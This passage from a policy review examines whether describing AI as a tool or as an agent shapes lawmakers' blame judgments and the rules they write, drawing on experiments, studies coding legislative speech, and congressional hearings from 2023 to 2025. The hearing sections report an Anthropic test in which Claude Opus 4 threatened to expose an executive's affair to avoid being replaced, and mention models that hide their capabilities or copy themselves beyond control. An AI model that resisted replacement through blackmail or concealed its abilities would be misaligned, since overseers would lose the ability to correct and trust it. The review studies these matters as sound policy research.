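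On a scale from 0 to 100, blame on the user fell from 88 in the first version to 36 in the second, while blame on the AI rose from 49 to 68. Blame on the developer was 78 in the first and 82 in the second, which is not a significant difference. Part of the user's fall must reflect intentions, because someone who orders a theft is guiltier than someone who asks for money. But the developer's result is a problem for the claim, because if legislators share these intuitions, a case of plain misuse will make them want to punish the user and also put duties on the developer, even if they don't believe the machine has tendencies of its own.

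Another of Carro's experiments bears on dispositions. It compared an AI that hacked banks because its user had asked for money with an AI that had developed a wish for power and decided for itself to get money. Blame on the user was 50 in the first case and 49 in the second, and blame on the AI was 74 and 73. When the AI had chosen the harmful means, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference to blame. The story did not mention a developer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's wish for power would have made people blame the developer more.

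When people blame an AI system, lawmakers face a practical problem because they cannot fine it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that blame. Each of 199 American participants acted as a juror in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and the deletion of a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, and 36% of them gave the AI some of it. They then learned that the law does not treat an AI system as a person that can be at fault, and they had to divide the fault again.

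Three jurors first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they reassigned the AI's share differently. One moved all of it to the deployer. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

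In 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user, even though the deployer could have absorbed it all. Much of this was proportional scaling, but in 27% of the cases the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which people judging a team of one human and one AI shifted responsibility onto the human.

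Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, and they gave jurors no separate developer to blame. Their result still weakens the argument that blaming the machine leads to rules that bind a company, because many people who blame the machine do not pass all of the blame to the company. The jurors who blamed the AI were also not especially inclined to see minds in machines. The correlations between blame and two measures of perceived mind were 0.12 and 0.11, and the true value of either could be zero.

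### From blame to policy

A few experiments have measured support for policies. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. People who read a positive message became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI. So a short text can change which policies people prefer. But this text gave readers a reason to favor AI by describing its benefits, and did not ask them to see AI as a tool or an agent.

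The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which measured support for policies to prevent harm from AI. Some participants read a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and one version added that it has no awareness. All the messages were about what AI is and how it can be biased, and none presented it as something that might deceive or pursue goals. In earlier interviews, the institute had tried comparing AI to a power saw that cuts grooves in wood and goes further and further off course if developers set it up with biased data. Although the saw is a tool, the comparison directs attention to the developers who set it up.

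Citizens may also have views on regulation that different wording would hardly change. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory schemes. People generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation by companies. The experiment varied the schemes' features but not the description of AI.

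The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change a policy preference concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and say what the city should do. In one experiment, the versions of the text differed by a single word. Among people who read that crime was a "beast", 71% proposed more enforcement, such as extra police and longer sentences. Among those who read that it was a "virus", 54% did, and a larger share proposed social reforms. Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them.

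Experiments on crime metaphors suggest a possible parallel for AI, but their findings are disputed. In the four experiments of *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the effect of describing crime as a beast, which must be caught, or a virus, which must be traced to its source. They added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before they read the text. People became more supportive of enforcement after reading about crime, whether the text called it a beast, a virus or neither. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor again made a difference.

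The dispute is also a reason for caution in studying how metaphors affect AI rules. A legislator who attends a hearing on chatbots and suicide may come out wanting stricter rules, and may also have adopted a witness's metaphor. Without a comparison group, an observer could easily attribute the legislator's view to the metaphor when it came from the facts presented at the hearing.

### Legislators as subjects

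Unlike the people in these experiments, legislators have staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and they return to the same subject for years. A single paragraph may therefore affect them less than it affects a student.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with a think tank, emailing 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. The emails also presented AI either as an ethical and social issue or as a matter of economic and technological competition. The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even though the subject was technical.

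This is good evidence that advocates can get lawmakers' attention with a story. It doesn't show which rules the lawmakers then preferred, because a legislator might click on a link to prepare an argument against regulation. The frames also differ from the ones at issue here, since a lawmaker can worry about the ethics of AI, or about competition with China, while thinking of AI as either a tool or an agent.

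Experience in office does not seem to protect politicians from framing effects. Lior Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. In the standard framing task, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the same outcomes are described either as lives saved or as lives lost. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on the wording. They were also more attached than citizens to whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. However, the gamble was abstract, and the politicians faced no lobbying or party instructions on it, as they might when voting on a law.

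*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulating AI rose significantly among local policymakers between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and that a majority of the Republicans among them were in favour by 2023. Public concern about AI was also rising in this period. The surveys can't separate the effect of any new way of describing AI from the effect of the new AI systems.

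No published experiment appears to have described AI to lawmakers as a tool or as an agent and then measured which policy instrument they chose. Researchers could run a simple one by giving legislators the same account of a shop's AI agent that invented a safety certificate, describing the software in one of the two ways, and asking whether the law should bind the shop, the developer or both. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough legislators. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, the smallest in the art experiment, researchers would need answers from about 350 legislators, which is two-thirds of the U.S. Congress but only about one in twenty state legislators.

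### When people dislike the remedy

All the experiments on wording assume that the description comes before the judgment about rules. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested the reverse in *Solution Aversion* (2014) and found that people's opinion of a remedy can affect whether they believe in the problem. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific statement about rising global temperatures together with a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' belief did not depend on the policy.

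Democrats can show the same habit. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control thought break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones.

Applied to AI, these results suggest that a legislator who dislikes federal licensing will be slower to believe that models deceive their testers if licensing is the proposed remedy. Calling AI a tool would then be a way to deny the problem. A legislator who already wants to restrain large technology companies would have the opposite incentive and might accept weak evidence of deception.

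Campbell and Kay studied members of the public and measured how big they believed a problem was, not how they chose to describe it. But legislators have a stronger motive to deny a problem than those participants did, because admitting that it exists can oblige a legislator to vote for the remedy.

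## Studies that count and code what lawmakers say

Legislators seldom take part in experiments, but they leave long public records of what they say about AI. Researchers code these records by marking each passage that fits one of a list of categories. Most of this research is about whether lawmakers expect AI to do good or harm, and very little is about whether they see it as a tool or an agent.

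### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped statements, usually about three lines long, into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators then took up: AI will bring vast benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last of these AI nationalism. She also noticed that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so, and at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among its uses.

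All three beliefs fit either frame. For example, a person can believe AI is unstoppable whether they see it as a useful tool or as a machine that deceives its makers. Leach argues that believing AI is inevitable discourages senators from trying to shape it, citing Blumenthal's prediction that a pause in AI development would not happen. But Blumenthal later sponsored the 2025 bill that would require developers to take part in federal testing of their largest models. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that Congress couldn't stop AI but could make its developers test it.

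Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which is too strong. Industry was the largest group at these hearings, but her figures are inconsistent. Her methods section counts 21 witnesses, while a later passage says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. Her appendix lists 21 names, eight of which she labels simply as technology industry. Three more, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, have that label alongside another, which brings the total to 11, a bare majority. Adding two former industry insiders would make it 13, or 62%, but people who have left an industry don't necessarily speak for it.

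It is also unclear whether this share was unusual. In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye studied witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 and found that academics made up a larger share when an issue was new to Congress. Seven of Leach's 21 witnesses have an academic label. The same count for other new technologies would show whether the AI industry's share of witnesses was larger than usual.

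Committees choose whom to invite, so even a large majority of industry witnesses would not prove that those witnesses had persuaded the senators. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) found that witnesses tended to reflect committee members' views in hearings on abortion, but not in hearings on genetically modified organisms. If AI hearings resemble the abortion hearings, some senators and witnesses will have agreed before anyone testified.

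### Innovation, ethics and competition

Daniel Schiff, who helped run the email experiment on state legislators, has also coded government documents. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as key to its AI strategy. The documents totaled about 2,300 pages, and most came from the executive branch. Schiff coded each paragraph for the problems and solutions it mentioned and for three frames: innovation, ethics and geopolitics.

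Almost every document mentioned innovation (59) and ethics (57), and 37 mentioned geopolitics. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Ethics appeared often in introductions and mission statements but much less often in the parts that proposed action. Just over half of the solutions Schiff coded were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

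This complicates any test of the link between frames and rules, because a description at the front of a document may be a poor guide to the measures further in. A bill could open by describing deceptive machines and then require only a study. Schiff coded everything alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. Two of the problem codes, "misuse and hostile actors" and "value alignment", are fairly close to the concerns behind the tool and agent frames, and a researcher could check which solutions appear alongside each. But solution codes such as "transparency" don't record whether a developer or a deployer would have to comply.

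Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared what Congress and the public wrote about AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. Of 1,477 congressional tweets, about 28% used an ethics frame, 28% an innovation frame and 13% a frame of competition with other countries. Among 4.9 million tweets from the public, the shares were 5%, 19% and 4%. Schiff then tested whether changes in one group's attention came before changes in the other's. Public discussion of AI in general or its economic side predicted later attention in Congress, but public discussion of ethics did not.

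Schiff warns that this method can provide only suggestive evidence about causes. A researcher could still use it to help test the causal claim by checking whether new descriptions of AI come before new kinds of bill. The three frames would need replacing, since each is compatible with describing AI as a tool or as an agent. Schiff also notes that talk of AI safety has grown since the years he studied.

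Studies of other parliaments show that researchers must separate how much lawmakers talk about AI from what they say about it. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It reports a steep rise in discussion of AI in every legislature studied, driven mainly by concerns about ethics and regulation, with an emphasis on defence in the United States and on economic innovation in Singapore. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, according to CAIS's summary of their study, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Politicians can talk much more about a subject while telling the same stories about it, so a rise in speeches after an alarming event is not evidence of a new frame.

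### State committees and machines with goals

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the study most relevant to the agent frame, examined reports by state AI committees in the United States. At the time, 31 states had set up such committees, and 18 of the committees had published reports. The researchers coded all 18, scoring each report's treatment of benefits and risks in nine areas from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. Benefits received more attention than risks. In government services, for example, benefits scored 83% of the possible total and risks 58%.

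The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on 65 documents, mostly from the research literature. Each figure in the table is the share of reports or documents that mention a risk.

| Risk | State committee reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
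| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 0% | 48% |

The committees mentioned fraud and disinformation about as often as researchers did, but they mentioned cyberattacks and weapons much less often, and none of them mentioned machines that pursue their own goals. They were far more likely than researchers to mention systems that work worse for some groups of people, and they often blamed this problem on biased training data. That explanation is close to a product frame, because the fault arises when someone builds the system. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the gap over machines with goals is partly a result of the comparison, because the documents in the catalogue were written to classify risks and so naturally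 list more of them.

Many committees recommended teaching people about AI, keeping humans in charge of important decisions and assessing risks. Texas's committee proposed a duty on deployers, both public and private, to assess the risks of high-risk deployments. These recommendations are roughly what we would expect from lawmakers who don't describe AI as an agent, if the claim is right. But if no committee described machines with their own goals, we have nothing to compare these recommendations with and can't tell whether such a committee would have recommended different rules.

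### Counting human-like words

No study appears to have coded how often legislators describe AI in human terms. The closest count is in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), which covers definitions of AI in 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019, whose authors included governments, charities and companies such as Microsoft. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. In a survey of 86 AI researchers, 66% preferred definitions based on how well a system achieves a specified task.

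Comparing AI with humans is weak evidence that someone sees it as an agent. One definition that Krafft and colleagues classify as human-like describes AI as the science of making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. A chess program meets that definition, but people don't expect it to deceive its owner.

Krafft and colleagues checked their result by searching for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own. This check would misclassify one of the best-known definitions in AI policy, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives". Krafft and colleagues praise that definition because it attributes the goals to people, not to the machine.

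Their measure of agreement is also generous. Three coders sorted the definitions into four types, and at least two of them agreed in 95% of cases. If the coders had picked types at random, with each type equally likely, at least two would have agreed 62.5% of the time.

Human-like verbs may reveal even less than human-like definitions. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that policymakers say AI "reasons" or "decides" because they lack other convenient words and because companies describe their products that way. The argument is plausible, though it rests on examples rather than a count. A lawmaker may say a program "decided" to deny a loan as casually as a driver says a car "refused" to start.

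### The closest study so far

One study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), compares how lawmakers describe AI with the remedies they propose. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 that connected AI with work. For each of those speeches, they recorded whether the speaker saw a threat to workers or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done about it.

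Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%. Speakers who saw a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. This was also true among social democrats, so the pattern isn't simply a difference between left-wing and right-wing parties.

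Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro coded the speeches without being told the speaker's party. Chueri and Törnberg compared its coding with a human coder's on 538 speeches, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 on whether a speech was about AI and work at all. It was 0.68 between the model and a second human coder on 190 speeches they had picked for difficulty. Agreement on threats, opportunities and responses was also high.

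This is good evidence that lawmakers' descriptions of AI often correlate with the policies they prefer. It isn't evidence for the claim about tools and agents, because threat and opportunity are different categories from tool and agent. For example, a union-backed legislator who calls workplace AI a tool that bosses use to spy on staff is describing it as both a threat and a tool. The category of regulation is also too broad to test the claim, since it includes bans, taxes on robots and bargaining rights for workers. Many of these rules bind employers who use AI but don't apply to the companies that build it.

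Another difficulty is that the diagnosis and the remedy came from the same speech, so the speaker may have made the diagnosis because they already wanted the remedy.

### How to code a speech and a bill

A direct test would record how each lawmaker described AI and which instrument that lawmaker backed. The first decision is how much text to code at a time. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) split 133 debates in the European Parliament into 19,538 sentences, because a speaker can change frames within a speech. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (2024), a study of German politics, collected 6,421 statements by politicians, experts and interest groups. Sentences suit the tool and agent frames better, if coders can also see the sentences before and after each one. A researcher could then calculate what share of each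 lawmaker's framed sentences used each frame.

The coding rules must exclude human-like wording that means little. DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) classify many kinds of human-like wording in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, which could help coders find candidate sentences. Hou and colleagues, whose experiment found that human-like language barely changed readers' judgments, also wrote instructions for a language model that detects such language. They tell the model not to flag a sentence merely because AI is its grammatical subject, and to leave out denials such as "AI does not understand language." Coders should be stricter still and mark the agent frame only when the speaker attributes a disposition to the system.

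Suppose a senator says, "These models learn in training to hide what they can do, so the companies that build them should have to let inspectors in before release." A researcher would code this invented sentence as follows.

| Question | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which frame? | Agent | Hiding abilities is a tendency from training that no user requested |
| Is there a product frame too? | No | The senator does not call the model defective |
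| Who caused the problem? | Unclear | The senator does not say whether the companies were careless |
| Which rule does the senator want? | Developer obligation, before harm | Inspectors would visit the builder before release |

The coder who chooses the frame should see only the first half of the sentence, up to the comma, so that the demand for inspectors can't influence the choice. The verbs "learn" and "hide" don't determine the frame by themselves. For example, the coder would assign no frame to "These models learn from millions of photographs." The question about cause tests Stone's theory, which predicts that blaming the developer will matter more than describing the machine as an agent.

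Two people should code the same sample independently, but raw agreement would not be enough to show that the categories work. When a frame is rare, coders can agree on most sentences because those sentences plainly lack it. If each coder marks ten of 100 sentences as agent-framed and only five are the same, they disagree about ten of the 15 sentences that at least one of them marked, yet agree on 90% of the sample. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.44.

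The outcome should come from bills, because lawmakers can demand a rule in a speech without ever proposing it. Other coders, who have not read the speeches, would record whether each AI bill that a lawmaker sponsors in the following year contains a use-based rule and whether it contains a developer obligation. Coders should also identify bills that reuse the same text. ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) found that a congressional bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, closely resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, as did a handful of bills each year. If ten legislators introduce one group's model bill, its description of AI and its rules will appear together ten times, although only one set of drafters put them together.

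The researcher would then compare lawmakers who are alike in other respects, such as party and committee. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, found that partisan alignments helped to explain where states adopted consumer protection on AI. Committees hear from different witnesses, which may also matter. Data for some of these comparisons already exist. *CoCoHD* (2024) collects congressional hearings that researchers can analyse by committee and by speaker. *C-QUERI* (2025) pairs lawmakers' questions with witnesses' answers, which helps coders distinguish a lawmaker's description of AI from a witness's.

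### When the subject explains the pattern

The most important variable to hold constant is a bill's subject. The following figures are invented to show why. Suppose lawmakers write 100 bills on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and advertising, and 100 on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. They use the tool frame in 80 of the everyday bills and the agent frame in 80 of the frontier bills. The table shows how many bills bind developers.

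| Subject | Tool-framed bills that bind developers | Agent-framed bills that bind developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday uses | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Frontier models | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| All bills | 35 of 100 (35%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Within each subject, bills that describe AI as an agent are as likely to impose obligations on developers as bills that describe it as a tool. Agent-framed bills do so nearly twice as often overall (bottom row) only because most of them are about frontier models, and bills about frontier models usually bind developers however their sponsors describe AI.

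The same problem may affect Chueri and Törnberg's result. A lawmaker speaking about software that monitors warehouse workers is likely to describe a threat and ask for regulation, while one speaking about a national AI strategy is likely to describe an opportunity and ask for investment. Both speeches count as being about AI and work, but their different subjects could explain both the diagnosis and the response.

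Comparing bills only within subjects can also hide a real effect. If a senator starts writing bills on frontier models because she has come to believe that AI systems have tendencies of their own, her new view has affected legislation through her choice of subject, and a comparison within subjects would miss it. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying lawmakers who did not choose the subject, such as the members of a committee whose chair has called a hearing on chatbots. If members who describe the chatbot as an agent later back duties on its developer more often than colleagues from the same party who call it a tool, the choice of subject can't explain the difference.

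## What lawmakers said in hearings from 2023 to June 2026

Congressional hearings are partly suited to comparing how lawmakers describe AI with the rules they write, because members of a committee hear the same witnesses on the same day. Members often describe AI and call for a rule within a few minutes, and the transcripts identify each speaker, so members' words can be separated from witnesses'.

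### A tool that needs a licence

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about regulating AI. Two of them called AI a tool but asked for different kinds of rules, according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

The testimony of Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, fits the claim. She said AI is "just a tool" that can serve different purposes, so she favored Congress regulating specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself". She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and she wanted companies to be required to test high-risk systems for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. She saw no need for a new agency.

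Her position became less clear-cut under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as "queen or king for a day", she wanted companies to disclose the data they train on and how their models perform, information that has to originate with the developer.

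OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people should think of GPT-4, the company's latest model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". Yet he proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Developers would have to pass safety tests, and outside experts would audit the results. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, which doesn't match his description of GPT-4 as a tool.

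Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and not for what models could do then. A defender of the claim could argue from this that he was talking about two different things, but he didn't say that the more advanced systems would stop being tools. He said their power called for the care that governments take with other very powerful technologies, which a person could believe while still seeing them as tools.

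Altman's commercial interests are another possible explanation, though their influence is hard to judge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, warned that heavy rules can keep small companies out of a market. But Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that startups should have more freedom.

Graham came closest to Altman's position. He asked why Altman was so willing to have an agency, said "But it's a tool", and then compared AI to a ladder. He said that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that there are also standards for making one. He had already pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and he ended by calling for an agency that could put an AI company out of business. He moved from the tool frame to the product frame within a minute and did not seem to see any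 tension between them, though there may not be any.

Hirono called AI a "game-changing tool" and told Montgomery that rules on uses would not be enough. She said the same system that writes a joke can help with election fraud, and she couldn't see how a law would tell such uses apart. The usual argument about hammers is that they have few uses, so a legislature can forbid the bad ones and leave the toolmaker alone. Hirono's objection points the other way, since having too many uses to list is a reason to regulate the tool itself. She agreed with Altman about the dangers of AGI, but she found a licensing scheme hard to picture and wanted Congress to give it more thought.

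Two other senators wanted the law to constrain AI developers but did not describe AI as having tendencies of its own. Peter Welch feared what "bad actors" would do with it, and said nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing. Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said the answer depended partly on how Americans used it. He distrusted agencies because he thought the industries they regulate usually capture them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

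No senator at the hearing relied on Montgomery's approach alone. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, wanted to restrict or ban some uses, but he also wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and pay for the harm they cause. Kennedy checked that he had understood Montgomery and moved on. He had imagined a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might use AI to kill everyone. This was about as extreme a danger as any senator raised that day, and it came from people using AI. Kennedy proposed no rule and worried that Congress would damage the technology by regulating what it did not understand.

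Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid anyone to deploy software that is capable of a harmful act, or forbid only the act. Altman said it should forbid both. A legislature can easily have both use-based rules and developer obligations, as it does when it sets safety standards for cars and also punishes dangerous driving, but the claim presents them as alternatives.

Social media is one likely reason that so much talk of tools led to rules for the companies that make them. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons all said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Several blamed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Graham told of a mother who complains three times to an app company about the bullying of her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child kills herself. This story is about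 a careless company, and it gives a senator grounds to regulate AI developers whether AI is a tool or an agent. Schneider and Ingram's theory, in which rules follow the popular image of the people they bind, fits this hearing better than the claim does.

Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and she wanted OpenAI to promise not to train its models on songs without the artists' consent. Her complaint also had nothing to do with tendencies. She objected to something the company does while building the model, so only a rule on the developer could prevent it.

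### A machine acting "on its own"

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023, and the witnesses spoke more about machines escaping control. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell said that language models learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process, so "we don't even know what their objectives are". The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024).

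Blumenthal's description of AI changed in ten weeks. In May he quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In July he opened with the fear of an out-of-control device that copies itself. Later he imagined an AI that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply.

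His proposals had changed too. In May he had warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and expertise. In July he said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, which would also research ways to stop an out-of-control AI. He listed testing, audits and licences for companies doing high-risk development. He also asked the witnesses about compulsory incident reports and "safety brakes", a means of shutting a system down.

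Blumenthal's description of AI and his preferred rules changed together, which is the kind of evidence the causal claim needs. But he had already backed testing and liability in May, so the new description can explain only what he added. He attributed the additions to the witnesses, telling them that their written testimony had reinforced his fears and that their suggestions could address those fears. Russell, for instance, proposed a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves, and Blumenthal later cited him when asking about safety brakes. If the description and the remedy both came from the witnesses, one need not have caused the other.

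Hawley heard the same testimony but did not describe AI as an agent. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. He asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and complained that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for work on ChatGPT. His remedy was still the right to sue companies that develop or deploy AI, which he and Blumenthal had by then put in a bill.

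Hawley has attached that remedy to several descriptions of AI. In May 2023 he proposed it after comparing AI to the printing press and the atom bomb, in July he presented it as a defence against corporate power, and in September 2025 he compared AI to a defective toy car. He kept the same rule while changing the description, as one would expect from Kingdon's theory of proposals in search of problems. His 2025 bill on scheming is an exception, because it paired a new description with a new rule.

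Senator Amy Klobuchar was concerned about people who use AI to deceive. She described fake videos of politicians and a swindler who imitates a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. She was working on a bill to label AI-generated election material, though she thought a label at the end of a video would not be enough. She also asked about a federal law to give people control over the use of their name, image and voice. Amodei pointed out that the voice scam was already illegal. Klobuchar's descriptions and rules fit the claim, though her worry about forgers could explain both.

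Witnesses proposed different rules for different harms. Bengio wanted licences and audits to guard against AI systems that pursue their own goals, and estimated that the right regulation might make such a "rogue AI" a hundred times less likely. His view of AI was the same when he discussed people who use AI to impersonate others, but there he wanted criminal penalties at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money.

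Amodei, by contrast, proposed one rule for very different harms. He expected misinformation immediately, help with biological weapons within two or three years, and danger from truly autonomous models some time after that. Only the first two require a person with bad intentions. He recommended that developers put new models through safety tests for all three before release. Tests can show whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen and whether it will try to copy itself, so a lawmaker can support testing without deciding which danger is more likely.

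Russell made a related argument about the liability of developers who release their models for anyone to download and alter. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, he said, the company would bear some of the liability, even if the packet carried a warning. Uranium has no goals, and the customer is plainly a criminal, but the seller is still partly responsible because it offered something so dangerous to anyone who wanted it. His argument would therefore apply to these developers even if every model were a perfectly obedient tool.

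### Rogue AI and the race with China

By June 2025 lawmakers could discuss experiments as well as forecasts. On 25 June the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, but that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

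Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, described AI quite literally as an agent. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. He said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe, and announced that he was writing an AGI Safety Act. He said the bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. That wording places the duty on the machine, but in practice the duty would have to fall on whoever builds or releases it.

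That day Krishnamoorthi introduced a different bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which he wrote with the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. It would restrict a user of AI, the federal government, by barring it from using Chinese and Russian models. He justified the bill by saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. He therefore backed one rule for runaway machines and another for a foreign company, each based on the danger it was meant to prevent.

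He also expected developers to prevent misuse. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek's model to write a blog post promoting eating disorders. DeepSeek's model wrote the post. Claude refused, which Krishnamoorthi said was how AI should work. Although a person made the harmful request in both cases, he judged the products by how they responded.

Other members were alarmed by the experiments but did not propose rules for developers. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, was disturbed by the idea that "my computer could turn on me" and asked Clark whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, but nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way. Dunn wasn't sure he felt much better. He then asked about hidden behaviour in Chinese models and about mistakes that Congress might make, and he shared another witness's concern about overregulation.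 Although Dunn described AI as an agent, he did not back any policy instrument.

Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad, and whether too much attention to safety would slow the United States down. Ritchie Torres of New York spoke of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and asked about tax credits for clean energy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the strategic surprises that could follow if AI automated research.

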